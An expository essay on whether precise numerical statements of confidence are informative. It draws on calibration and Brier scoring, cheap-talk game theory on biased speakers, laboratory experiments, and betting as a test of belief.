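# Whether an exact statement of confidence tells you anything when it costs nothing to make

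## What a free and exact statement of confidence could tell a listener

People sometimes use a number to say how confident they are, as in "I am 70% sure the train leaves at nine." Philosophers and statisticians call a person's degree of belief a credence, and usually write it as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A stated confidence is the degree of belief the speaker reports. It may differ from the speaker's credence, because people sometimes misreport what they think and sometimes don't quite know what they think. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, also produce such numbers when users ask for them.

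Reports of confidence differ in precision, meaning how finely they divide the scale. Someone might choose among seven phrases running from "almost certainly not" to "almost certainly", or among the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100. A speaker who says 54% seems to tell her listener more than one who says "slightly more likely than not", but it is unclear whether she does, since in ordinary conversation nothing happens to her if 54 should have been 50 or 60. Economists call such talk "cheap talk", which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". The speaker loses nothing by sending them and commits herself to nothing, and the listener cannot check them. Much of the confidence people state about history, other people's motives or the distant future fits that description.

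### An argument over 54%

In 2010, members of an internet forum about reasoning played a game. Each posted a belief that the others would probably reject, with a rough probability, and readers voted up the entries they disagreed with. An entry giving 95% to the reality of flying saucers received enough votes to top the site's list of best comments. One member stated his confidence in words rather than as a number, saying he was absolutely certain that numerical probabilities for common-sense beliefs are meaningless, except perhaps as a vague figure of speech.

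The sceptic's argument started from psychology. The brain makes most everyday judgements through processes that we can't observe by introspection, and these produce a rough feeling of certainty with no number attached. People who want a number can translate the feeling into a percentage by whatever habit they have, but then the percentage adds nothing to "fairly sure". Or they can do a probability calculation that played no part in producing the belief and attach the result to it afterwards, which the sceptic thought plainly fallacious.

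Another member answered that probabilities constrain one another. Anyone who gives the Democrats a 40% chance of keeping their majority in the House and the Republicans a 70% chance of taking it has made a mistake, and meaningless statements can't be mistaken. The sceptic replied that a guess can conflict with other figures too. Suppose somebody who has made no observations insists that an asteroid weighs 4.5237 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. That conflicts with the claim that the asteroid is a sphere one kilometre in radius and as dense as water, which would weigh about 4.2 × 10¹² kilograms, but the five-digit figure is still a guess. The sceptic seems right, because checking for consistency can expose a bad set of numbers, but wild guesses will also pass if the guesser does the arithmetic carefully.

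The sceptic's most effective opponent argued that even if the 54% had a bogus origin, it marked the point between the bets the speaker would take on the claim and the bets the speaker would refuse. The sceptic asked why the speaker had stopped at two digits instead of giving a dozen more. The opponent replied that further digits take more effort and matter less, though a bet at finer odds would force the speaker to settle on a finer cut-off. On this reading, "54%" is primarily a claim about the speaker, unlike a guess at the asteroid's mass, which is a claim about the asteroid.

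The sceptic then conceded part of the point, using his own example. One person says that a project will probably fail. A colleague asks whether that means 90%, and the first person says it's more like 80%. The colleague now knows something that "probably" had left open, so the sceptic withdrew the word "vague". He still held that the number works like a metaphor, by calling up a similar feeling of certainty in the hearer, and that nobody can legitimately use it in a calculation.

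If an exact probability tells a listener something, it is hard to rule out calculating with it. Say the colleague controls the budget, and the project returns 10 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. At an 80% chance of failure, the expected result is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.8, so she should continue. At 90%, it is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.35, so she should stop. If the correction from 90% to 80% told her anything worth knowing, surely she would use it in a calculation like this. She need not accept the number completely. One participant in the thread compared a common-sense probability to the result of a small study: people use it when they have nothing better, give it less weight than a large study, and combine it with what they already believe. The sceptic granted that such a number then has some meaning, but thought it would rarely be better than a plain verbal statement.

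The budget example also shows how far he might be right. The break-even point is about an 87% chance of failure, so "80%", "84%" and "probably, but I wouldn't call it 90" all lead to the same decision. Extra precision helps the listener only when one of her decision thresholds falls between the estimates it distinguishes.

### Three questions about one number

Much of the thread consisted of people answering different questions. When somebody asked the sceptic whether he was merely worried that people's percentages match actual frequencies badly, he said no, his objection was fundamental. Further down he was arguing that a good match is impossible in practice outside a few special cases, which is a worry about frequencies. A listener who hears "54%" can ask at least three separate things about it:

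- *Sincerity*: does the report match the speaker's credence?
- *Fineness*: is the credence itself definite enough to tell 54 from 50 or 60?
- *Accuracy*: does the number track the world, so that things which get 54% happen about 54% of the time?

A report can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. Suppose a woman's friend asks her whether a café opens on Mondays. She leans faintly towards yes and says 54% because that number occurs to her. The report is sincere, since she is hiding nothing. But it fails the other two tests, because after lunch she would say 60% with just as much conviction, and her faint memories of opening hours turn out wrong three times in four.

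Suppose a used-car dealer calculates from his repair records that a gearbox has a 31% chance of lasting two more years. His credence is precise, because he would price a warranty differently at 30% and at 32%. But he tells the buyer that the chance is 54%. His records also come from an older model, and only one in ten gearboxes of this type lasts that long.

A statement of confidence can be accurate without reflecting what the speaker thinks. Suppose a junior analyst feels that a merger will very likely go through, but has no more precise view than that. Her firm's statistical model gives 54%, and she reports 54% because her manager expects the model's figure. About 54% of the mergers to which the model has given that figure have closed, so her manager can learn about the merger's chances from her report, but not what she thinks of them.

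Philosophers disagree about whether credences should be precise. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that they should, and describes his opponents' views. Scott Sturgeon thinks that evidence is usually fuzzy and that fuzzy evidence warrants at best a fuzzy attitude. Peter Walley thinks that beliefs should stay indeterminate when there is little evidence. Mark Kaplan has called the demand for sharp probabilities "the sin of false precision". If they are right, a person with little evidence who reports 54% confidence is being more precise than her evidence justifies. These views are about how precise credences should be, so they don't settle how precise people's credences actually are.

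A bare percentage doesn't show how precisely it is meant. In the 2010 thread, one participant put the chance of a murder defendant's guilt at one in a thousand, then had to explain that he meant to distinguish it from one in a hundred, not from two in a thousand. A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose two people sincerely say there is a 50% chance of heads on the next toss of an unfamiliar coin. One has tossed it a thousand times and seen 500 heads, and the other has never tossed it. If both started by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, seeing ten heads in a row would move the first person's estimate to about 50.5% and the second's to about 92%.

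### Scoring many statements at once

One outcome can't show whether "54%" was accurate, because 54% allows for the event happening or not happening. Judging accuracy takes many statements, and researchers look at two aspects of it, calibration and discrimination. A person is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen. She discriminates well if her higher probabilities separate what turns out true from what turns out false. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between her stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

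Suppose Ines and Paul each state their confidence in the same ten predictions, five of which come true. Ines knows only that half of all such predictions come true, so she says 50% every time. Paul says 80% for five of the predictions, four of which come true, and 20% for the other five, one of which comes true.

| Forecaster | Stated | Questions | Came true | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
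| Ines | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 |
| Paul | 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| Paul | 20% | 5 | 1 | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

Dividing by ten gives Ines a Brier score of 0.25 and Paul a score of 1.60 / 10 = 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, so Paul's advantage of 0.09 comes entirely from discrimination. The questions in each of his groups came true at a rate 30 percentage points away from the overall rate of 50%, and 0.3² is 0.09. Anyone who knows the base rate (how often things of this kind happen in general) can be calibrated by giving it every time, as Ines does, but this tells listeners nothing about any particular case.

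Another forecaster, Ruth, says 54% for all ten questions. Her score is (5 × 0.46² + 5 × 0.54²) / 10 = 0.2516, slightly worse than Ines's with her round 50%. Paul beats them both using only two round numbers. Finer numbers improve a score when the finer distinctions match real differences in what happens. Researchers can test for that by rounding a person's forecasts and checking whether her score gets worse.

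The Brier score has another useful property. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a speaker gets the best expected score by stating her actual credence. If her credence is *p* and she states *r*, she expects a score of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) doesn't depend on what she says. The term (*r* − *p*)² is zero when *r* equals *p* and grows as *r* moves away from *p* in either direction, so she expects to do best by honestly reporting *p*.

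By the same formula, a speaker with a credence of 0.54 who says 50% expects to lose only 0.04² = 0.0016, compared with the 0.09 that separated Paul from Ines. An observer would also need about 600 statements of "54%" with known outcomes to tell a true rate of 54% from one of 50%, with a gap of twice the usual sampling error. Very few people make 600 such statements about anything, and for many common-sense beliefs no outcomes will ever be known.

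### Free to say, or impossible to check

One complaint about the 54% is that it cost nothing to say, and another is that nobody can find out whether it was any good. Either can be true without the other. A man who regularly tells his neighbour the chance of rain tomorrow pays nothing to do so, yet the neighbour can write down the forecasts and score them at the end of the year. Someone who buys a billboard to announce 95% confidence in flying saucers has spent a good deal of money without making the claim any easier to check.

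Economists study paid messages of the billboard type. In *Money Talks?*, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2015) ran an experiment in which the person with private information could send free messages, use money, or do both. Burning money makes a message expensive but gives the receiver no way to check whether it is true, so she can only ask herself why the sender would have paid. Definitions of cheap talk differ on whether the message must also be impossible to check. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, requires only that the message have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin also require that it not commit the sender to anything and that the receiver be unable to check it.

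Even when the outcome is known, it helps test whether a forecast was accurate but doesn't show whether the speaker believed it. If it rains after the man at the fence said 54%, his neighbour still doesn't know whether his credence was 0.54, or whether he had one that exact. To test his sincerity, she needs other evidence, such as the choices he makes when the forecast matters to him.

Farrell and Rabin think a message can be worth something even if it is free and nobody can check it. They regard the common objection, that speakers would have no reason to tell the truth, as a confusion. Talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but listeners act on what they hear, and the speaker may care a great deal about the effects of those actions.

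In their example, a company called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. If she has high ability and gets the demanding job, she gains 2 and Rayco gains 1. If she has low ability and gets the undemanding job, she gains 1 and Rayco gains 3. If the job doesn't match her ability, neither gains anything. Sally has no reason to lie, since a lie would put her in the wrong job, so she tells Rayco her ability and Rayco believes her. Averaged over the two possibilities, Rayco gains 2 and Sally gains 1.5.

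The game also has an equilibrium in which Rayco learns nothing from Sally. If Rayco ignores whatever she says, she has no reason to make her statements depend on her ability, and if they don't depend on it, Rayco is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Rayco then always gives Sally the undemanding job, since it expects 1.5 from that and only 0.5 from the demanding one. Sally's average falls to 0.5, and both are worse off. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium of this kind, and that some games have no other kind, such as those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

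Farrell and Rabin call the babbling outcome absurd in Sally's case, and it is hard to disagree. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message. If she would want that only when the message is true, they believe her. So Rayco can believe Sally even though her message was free and Rayco couldn't check it.

But the message was very simple. Sally picks one of two statements, and Rayco picks one of two jobs. Suppose two hikers at a fork want to reach the same hut, and one says she is 54% sure of the left-hand path. Her companion has every reason to believe that she means it. If the paths are equally long, though, he will do the same as if she had said "left, I think". The exact figure starts to matter if the left-hand path is a little steeper, so that he would take it at 54% but not at 51%, and only if she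 can tell those two levels of confidence apart.

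## How much precision survives when speaker and listener want different things

The two hikers both wanted to reach the hut, so neither had a reason to misstate a number. Often the speaker wants something a little different from the listener. Suppose Nadia, an engineer, tells her manager how likely a prototype is to pass its safety test, and he uses her answer to decide how much to spend before the result comes in. She wants him to be slightly more optimistic than she is, because that brings her team money, but not wildly optimistic, because she would have to answer for the waste. She can state any percentage as easily as any other, and he can't check what she thinks.

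Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, in equilibrium, a speaker whose aims differ from the listener's can convey roughly where her number lies, but not exactly. How precise she can be depends on how far apart their aims are.

### The model with a credence as the secret

Economists mostly apply a simple version of the model, which Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, calls "the workhorse for applied work". With Nadia's credence as the hidden number, it looks like this:

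- Her credence, *p*, can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and before she speaks her manager considers all values equally likely.
- After she speaks he settles on an estimate, *a*, and loses (*a* − *p*)². He wants his estimate to match her credence.
- She loses (*a* − *p* − *b*)². She wants his estimate to be higher than her credence by *b*, her bias, which both of them know.

The squared loss suits this case because, if Nadia's credence is accurate, the manager's loss equals the amount that not knowing her credence adds to his expected Brier score. When her message leaves a range of credences possible, his best estimate is their average.

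### Why exact reports unravel

Suppose Nadia's credence is 54% and her bias is five percentage points, so she wants her manager to estimate 59%. If he takes her numbers at face value, she says 59%. Once he notices and starts subtracting five points from whatever she says, she says 64%. As Farrell and Rabin put it for Sally and Rayco, the speaker can add back any discount the listener applies, on top of her bias.

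A cleverer code doesn't help. If every credence had its own message and the manager could decode it, Nadia at 54% would do better to send the message for 59%. Any bias above zero gives her a reason to misreport, so exact reports can't be an equilibrium.

Farrell and Rabin argue that a message can be meaningful without being precise, so Nadia's talk need not be worthless. If the manager only ever forms a few different estimates, even Nadia's smallest possible exaggeration may push the manager's estimate so far past the one she wants that she prefers to tell the truth.

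Take the case of two messages, "low" and "high", with the boundary at a credence of *x*. On hearing "low", the manager knows only that her credence is between 0 and *x*, so he estimates *x*/2. On hearing "high", he estimates (1 + *x*)/2. A speaker whose credence is exactly *x* must like both estimates equally, or else speakers near the boundary would switch. The estimate she wants, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

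*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = *x*/2 + 1/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.05, the boundary is 40%, and the manager estimates 20% if Nadia says "low" and 70% if she says "high". If her credence is 39%, she would like him to think 44%. Being honest would leave his estimate 24 points below that, and exaggerating would leave it 26 points above, so she says "low".

The same reasoning works for any number of messages. For a speaker at the boundary between a lower interval of length *L* and an upper one of length *U*, the lower message gives an estimate *L*/2 + *b* below what she wants, and the upper message gives one *U*/2 − *b* above it. These gaps must be equal, so *U* = *L* + 4*b*, and each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

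If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions about what the two sides want. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in their proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

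### From three intervals to 101

With a bias of 0.05, three intervals are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6. Four are not, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2. The lowest interval has length 0.4/3, and the next two are longer by 0.2 each time:

| Nadia's credence | Length of the interval | Manager's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 13.3% | 13.3 points | 6.7% |
| 13.3% to 46.7% | 33.3 points | 30% |
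| 46.7% to 100% | 53.3 points | 73.3% |

So a speaker who is 54% sure gets the same reaction as one who is 50%, 60% or 99% sure. She can still say "54%", but in this equilibrium her manager learns no more from it than from "80%" or "probably", because speakers who are anywhere from 47% to 100% sure might have said any of these.

The intervals are shortest at the low end because a low number goes against Nadia's interest. When she says the prototype will probably fail, her manager can place her credence within 13 points, but when she is optimistic, he has to allow for the possibility that she only wants to sound that way.

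A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, with boundaries near 2%, 9%, 19%, 33%, 51% and 74%. Her manager can now tell 54% from 50%, because the 51% boundary falls between them, but he still can't tell 54% from 60%. His estimate also jumps at that boundary, from 42% if she is 51% sure to 63% if she is 52% sure.

The next table gives the largest possible number of intervals and the manager's typical error for several sizes of bias. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between his estimate and her credence.

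| Bias | Most intervals possible | Manager's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 28.9 points |
| 0.1 | 2 | 17.6 points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 12.6 points |
| 0.01 | 7 | 5.7 points |
| 0.001 | 22 | 1.8 points |

The more precise the messages are, the more closely the speaker's and listener's interests must match. Doubling the number of intervals requires the bias to fall to about a quarter of its size. A scale of seven verbal categories survives if the bias is below 1/84, or about 1.2 percentage points. Keeping 101 separate messages, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, requires a bias below 1/20,200, or about five thousandths of a percentage point. It is hard to think of two people whose wishes differ by so little but still differ. Even just under that limit, the 101 intervals would be very uneven, ranging from almost nothing at the bottom to about two percentage points at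 the top.

But the first few intervals remove most of the manager's error. With no message, the average squared error is 1/12, or 0.083. Three intervals cut it by 81%, to 0.016, and seven cut it by 96%, to 0.0033. So a mild conflict of interest deprives the listener of the last digit or so of a percentage but leaves most of the information in place.

Nadia also loses from her bias. Because her manager allows for it, his estimates are right on average, so she never gets the extra optimism she wants. Her average loss is his plus *b*², which comes to about 0.018 when her bias is 0.05. It would be only 0.0025 if she could commit to honesty in advance. She would choose to do so, but free talk doesn't bind her.

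These results give only an upper limit on precision. When three intervals are possible, two and one are possible too, and people need not use the finest division. Farrell and Rabin rejected the rule that people will reveal as much as their incentives allow. In their counterexample, Sally knows which of two tasks needs doing. She earns 2 if Rayco hires her for the right task and 3 if it hires her as a manager who picks the task herself. In one equilibrium she reveals the task before Rayco hires her, but this requires Rayco to interpret every possible remark, including a refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks. If they share a language, she can decline to say and Rayco will understand that she has declined. Nadia may likewise tell her manager that it is "too early to tell".

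### No bias, one fixed aim, or no stake at all

When the bias is zero, the intervals no longer have to grow and can be arbitrarily short, so full precision is possible. Nadia wants her manager's estimate to equal her credence, so she reports 54% and he believes her. Babbling is also still possible, as it was for Sally.

Farrell and Rabin add that even the informative outcome doesn't determine which words go with which facts. Sally could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, as long as Rayco understood the code. In practice, this problem doesn't arise with percentages because people already share a meaning for them.

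At the opposite extreme, the speaker wants the same reaction whatever she knows. Farrell and Rabin change Sally's example so that the demanding job pays better and she wants it whether or not she can do it. Rayco now learns nothing from "My ability is high", since a low-ability Sally would say the same. Nadia would be in this position if her team's survival depended on her manager being as optimistic as possible. If any two messages led him to different estimates, she would always choose the one that gave the higher estimate. In the simple model, communication fails well before that point. At a bias of 0.25, the formula for two messages puts the boundary at 1/2 − 2 × 0.25 = 0, so the "low" message would have no range of values to cover.

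A small exception arises if Nadia says only whether her credence lies in the middle half of the scale or outside it. Either message leaves her manager's estimate at 50%, so she gains nothing by lying. He could learn that she is fairly sure of the outcome without learning which outcome she expects. This would not help with his spending decision, though, and if he began to act on it in a way she cared about, she might start lying about that too.

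Many statements like "54%" come from speakers who don't care what the listener concludes. Someone asked at dinner whether a medieval king was murdered may only want to keep the conversation going. Having no stake is different from having no bias. A speaker with zero bias loses if her listener gets it wrong, so she has a reason to be accurate. A speaker with no stake is equally happy with every answer she could give, so telling the exact truth is an optimal strategy for her, but so is rounding to the nearest ten or picking a number at random.

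So her number can be informative even if she loses nothing by stating it. The model doesn't determine what she says, so considerations too small to appear in it will. A slight dislike of lying is enough to make her sincere, but if she also slightly dislikes effort, she will say "fifty-fifty" instead of working out whether she means 54. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. This is some reason to expect a disinterested speaker to be sincere, but much weaker evidence that she will take the trouble to be exact.

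### When lying costs something

Talk is seldom entirely costless. Kartik lists reasons a false claim might cost the speaker something: an audit might catch her, faking the evidence takes work, and many people dislike lying. In his model, bigger lies cost more. If Nadia's credence is *p* and she claims *c*, her cost is *k*(*c* − *p*)², where a larger *k* makes lying more costly.

Kartik proves that no cost of lying, however large, makes every speaker reveal their exact credence. In the equilibria he focuses on, speakers with lower credences exaggerate, but the listener can still infer their exact credence from what they claim. Speakers with the highest credences all make the top claim.

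In his equations, with a bias of 0.05 and *k* = 1, every speaker adds almost exactly five points, except near the bottom of the scale. Nadia, who is 54% confident, says 59%, and her manager subtracts five points and arrives at 54%. If talk were free, she would go on to 64%, but here each further point of exaggeration costs more than the last, so she stops at 59%. If she said 54% to avoid the cost, he would still subtract five points and end up at 49%.

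Speakers can't claim more than 100%, so everyone whose confidence is above about 93% says 100%, and the manager takes that to mean 97%. If the penalty for lying is smaller, at *k* = 0.25, Nadia has to say 73% to be understood as 54%, and everyone above about 80% says 100%.

In these two cases the listener recovers most credences exactly, whereas free talk would have given him three intervals. This improvement disappears when *k* is close to zero. Almost all speakers then claim 100%, and they form as many groups as they would with free talk. The manager has to tell the groups apart by how they phrase the claim. A lying cost also means talk can be informative under greater conflict, because it raises the bias at which talk becomes uninformative from 0.25 to 0.25 + *k*.

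Gullible listeners have a similar effect. If the listener might take numbers at face value, a huge exaggeration could push him far past what even the speaker wants, so she holds back. Kartik shows that a chance *q* of meeting such a listener works like a penalty with *k* = *q*/(1 − *q*), so a one-in-five chance gives 0.25. The penalty is smallest when she makes the claim she would like a believer to accept, rather than when she tells the truth.

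Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, asks what happens when the speaker finds it costly to depart from some private reference point. An analyst, for example, might find it awkward to report a number far from the output of a valuation model that his client never sees. Different analysts have different models, so the same belief produces a spread of reports instead of a few clumps. Even a very small cost can then bring the listener close to knowing everything, though the speaker's reports become more and more inflated as the listener approaches that point. At exactly zero cost, the listener can again learn only which interval the speaker's belief falls in.

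The strongest version of this result is a bad fit for percentages, even though the result seems to favor exact numbers. It suits reports that can rise without limit, such as price targets, but a probability can't go above 100%. Bertomeu finds that a ceiling on reports can still make speakers bunch at it, as in Kartik's model. He also finds that both sides do better with plain free talk when their interests nearly coincide, because tying reports to private models adds the models' errors.

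### Wanting to look well informed

Some speakers don't care what the listener does about the question, but do care whether he thinks they are clever. Economists call this reputational cheap talk, after a 2006 article of that title by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen. Such a speaker can look more accurate by giving a less accurate report, as an example shows.

Omar is a new analyst, and his boss wants to find out how good he is. Everyone starts out giving a merger an 80% chance of closing. Half of all analysts are good, and their private research is right nine times in ten. The other half are poor, and theirs is right five times in ten. Omar doesn't know which kind he is, so he trusts his research to be right seven times in ten. It points to the merger failing, so by Bayes' rule his credence drops from 80% to 63%. If it had pointed to success, his credence would have risen to 90%.

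Suppose Omar's boss believes whatever he reports. If Omar says 63%, his boss can tell that the research pointed to failure. If the merger then fails, his boss will raise the chance that Omar is good from 50% to 64%; if it closes, he will lower it to 17%. Omar himself puts the chance of closing at 63%, so if he reports that honestly, he expects his boss's estimate of him to average 0.37 × 64% + 0.63 × 17%, or about 34%. If he says 90%, as though his research had pointed to success, he expects an average of about 47%, so he says 90%. A boss who expects this learns nothing from the number and still puts the chance of closing at 80%.

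Omar still misreports his confidence, even though he has no stake in the merger and the outcome becomes known. He would be honest if his boss paid him by his Brier score. But his boss is trying to judge Omar's ability, and does so by asking whether his research was right.

When nobody will ever learn the outcome, a speaker who wants to look knowledgeable will say 5% or 95%. A well-informed person usually has a credence near 0 or 100%, so saying 54% would be admitting that she doesn't know much. Her listener may still learn which way she leans, since she has no reason to hide it, but he can't learn how sure she is.

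Concern for reputation can also encourage honesty. Kartik mentions stock analysts whose firms do business with the companies they cover. They face pressure to talk up the shares, but accurate recommendations improve their pay and reputation, and he treats this as raising their cost of lying. Whether reputation helps or hurts honesty seems to depend on whether the listener can tell an honest forecast of 63% that turned out wrong from a foolish one, which is easier over a hundred forecasts than over one.

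### What people do in the laboratory

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a computer showed the sender a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender could send one of these numbers as a message, or have the computer pick one at random from a set of them. The receiver saw the message and chose an action from 1 to 9. She earned 110 points if her action matched the true number, and fewer the further off it was. The sender earned most if the receiver's action was above the true number by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, depending on the round. Everyone could see the payoffs, and no two people played together more than once.

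Cai and Wang measured how closely messages and actions followed the true number, using correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. They compared these with the most informative equilibrium:

| Sender's bias | Numbers that share a message in equilibrium | True number and message: equilibrium | Laboratory | True number and action: equilibrium | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
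| 0.5 | none | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1 and 3; 5, 7 and 9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | all five | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As the theory implies, people communicated less when their interests were further apart. But from a bias of 1.2 upwards, senders' messages revealed more than they would in equilibrium, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication. This was clearest at a bias of 4, where in equilibrium messages carry no information and receivers always choose 5. In the experiment, receivers' actions had a correlation of 0.54 with the messages.

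Those senders were hardly honest. When the message was "5", the true number was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%, and it averaged 3.25. Many senders added their bias to the true number. A listener can still learn from that kind of exaggeration, because if a sender always adds 4, the listener can subtract 4 to get the true number.

The messages contained some information, but receivers as a group did worse than if they had ignored them. At a bias of 4, receivers averaged 65.8 points, against the 71.6 they could have expected from ignoring every message, while senders averaged 36.9 against 29.5. At biases of 1.2 and 2, receivers' actions followed the truth slightly less closely than in equilibrium, even though the messages followed it more closely. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* criticises Cai and Wang for not checking whether senders could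 systematically fool receivers, which they can't do in equilibrium.

Cai and Wang explain the pattern by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe everything. Other senders add their bias because they expect to be believed, and other receivers subtract it because they expect exaggeration. About three quarters of the subjects fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. They didn't move closer to equilibrium with practice over 31 rounds. The result also seems to hold elsewhere, since Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects.

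One could object that these experiments force people to be exact, since someone who can only send a number can't easily say "somewhere in the upper half". Minozzi and Woon tested this with 74 people in Pittsburgh in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (2025). The secret was a whole number from −100 to 100. In some sessions senders chose a number on a slider, and in others they typed whatever they liked. Senders wanted the receiver's action to be 80 above the secret for 15 rounds, then 40 above it for another 15.

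In Minozzi and Woon's experiment, the biases were 0.4 and 0.2 of the length of a 200-unit scale. In equilibrium, the larger bias rules out communication, while the smaller lets the sender reveal only which of two intervals contains the secret, with the boundary at −80, a tenth of the way up the scale. If everyone had played the most informative equilibrium, the correlation between secrets and actions over all the rounds would have been about 0.37. The actual correlation was 0.47 with the slider and 0.64 with typed messages. Minozzi and Woon had expected free text to reduce overcommunication, but it increased it.

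Receivers came closer to the secret value when senders wrote sentences than when they sent exact numbers. There were only six sessions, three of each kind, too few to put much weight on the size of the gap. But the finding counts against the idea that a precise scale is enough to make people communicate more precisely. Minozzi and Woon conclude from 25 years of such experiments that there is little or no support for the predicted intervals. People do reveal less as their interests diverge, but they do it by exaggerating.

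Every sender in these games read the secret off a screen, so the experiments measure how much of an exact number people will pass on when they have a motive to distort it. They pass on more than the theory allows. Nadia, however, has to come up with her number herself. If she would say 54% before lunch and 60% after it, her manager can't rely on differences of a few points, even if she is perfectly honest.

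## What bets can and cannot reveal about an exact degree of belief

Nadia's manager could offer her bets on the safety test to see how definite her 54% is. In the 2010 forum thread, the sceptic's opponent linked a stated probability to the bets the speaker would accept.

Frank Ramsey defined credence in terms of betting in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti arrived at the definition independently. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. A person's credence in the claim is 54% if she would buy the ticket for anything less than $54 and sell it for anything more. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* gives the same rule in terms of odds. Someone with a credence of 54/100 bets at odds of 46 to 54, so she risks $54 to win $46.

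Betting shows what is wrong with giving the Democrats a 40% chance of keeping the House and the Republicans a 70% chance of taking it. Anyone who means both numbers will pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the Democrats win, and $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if the Republicans win. Only one of the tickets can pay out, so they spend $110 to get back $100.

Ramsey thought people bet in this sense whenever they act on something uncertain. In one of his examples, a man at a crossroads thinks he knows which road to take, but sees somebody across the fields whom he could ask. The distance he is willing to walk to ask shows how confident he is. Suppose taking the wrong road would add an hour to his journey. Asking is then worth up to 30 minutes of his time if he is 50% sure of his choice, and up to 27 minutes and 36 seconds if he is 54% sure.

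So an observer can tell from his behaviour whether he is 54% or 50% sure only if asking takes between 27.6 and 30 minutes. If it takes ten minutes, he will ask in either case, and the observer learns only that he is less than 83% sure. Most decisions are like this, because the confidence level at which the choice changes is rarely close to the one in dispute.

### A bet over dinner

*Separating Cheap Talk from Truly Held Beliefs* (Giberson, 2007) quotes a story from Riccardo Rebonato's book *Plight of the Fortune Tellers*. In the 1990s, many people in Britain feared an epidemic of the human form of mad cow disease, and newspapers wrote of hundreds of thousands of deaths. Rebonato had looked at the case numbers and thought the danger greatly exaggerated. When a friend, a university lecturer, told him he was convinced that hundreds of thousands of people would die, Rebonato offered him a bet,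 to be settled in ten years, at odds that were very attractive for anyone who believed that. The friend refused, saying that one doesn't bet on these things, that the proposal was distasteful and that he wasn't a betting man anyway.

The refusal is some evidence that the friend was less sure than he sounded. But all three of his excuses could have been true, and many people would refuse to bet on a deadly epidemic even if they sincerely expected one. The epidemic never came, so he was wrong, but he may still have been sincere.

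Rebonato would have learned more if his friend had accepted the bet. Suppose Rebonato had offered to pay $400 if the epidemic came, against $100 from his friend if it didn't. Anyone who accepts that for the money must think the epidemic is at least 20% likely. So accepting would have shown that the friend wasn't just repeating the newspapers, but not whether he was 25% or 95% sure.

Giberson would like political commentators to back their published claims with money, by subsidising prediction markets out of their book royalties. Those who were honest and right would earn more, those who were honest and wrong would subsidise more thoughtful people, and the dishonest would avoid saying anything specific. He mentions the most famous bet of this kind, made in 1980 between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich expected scarcity and bet that five metals would be more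 expensive ten years later, but he lost. By accepting the bet, he showed that he meant what he had been saying, but not how sure he was.

### What the later digits are worth

An experimenter could measure a credence more finely by making a series of offers, each priced at the midpoint of the range that the previous answers left open. Seven offers are enough to find someone's price for a $100 ticket to the nearest dollar, and fourteen are enough to find it to the nearest cent. Few people would answer fourteen offers about a medieval king, but researchers can put thousands of bets to a language model.

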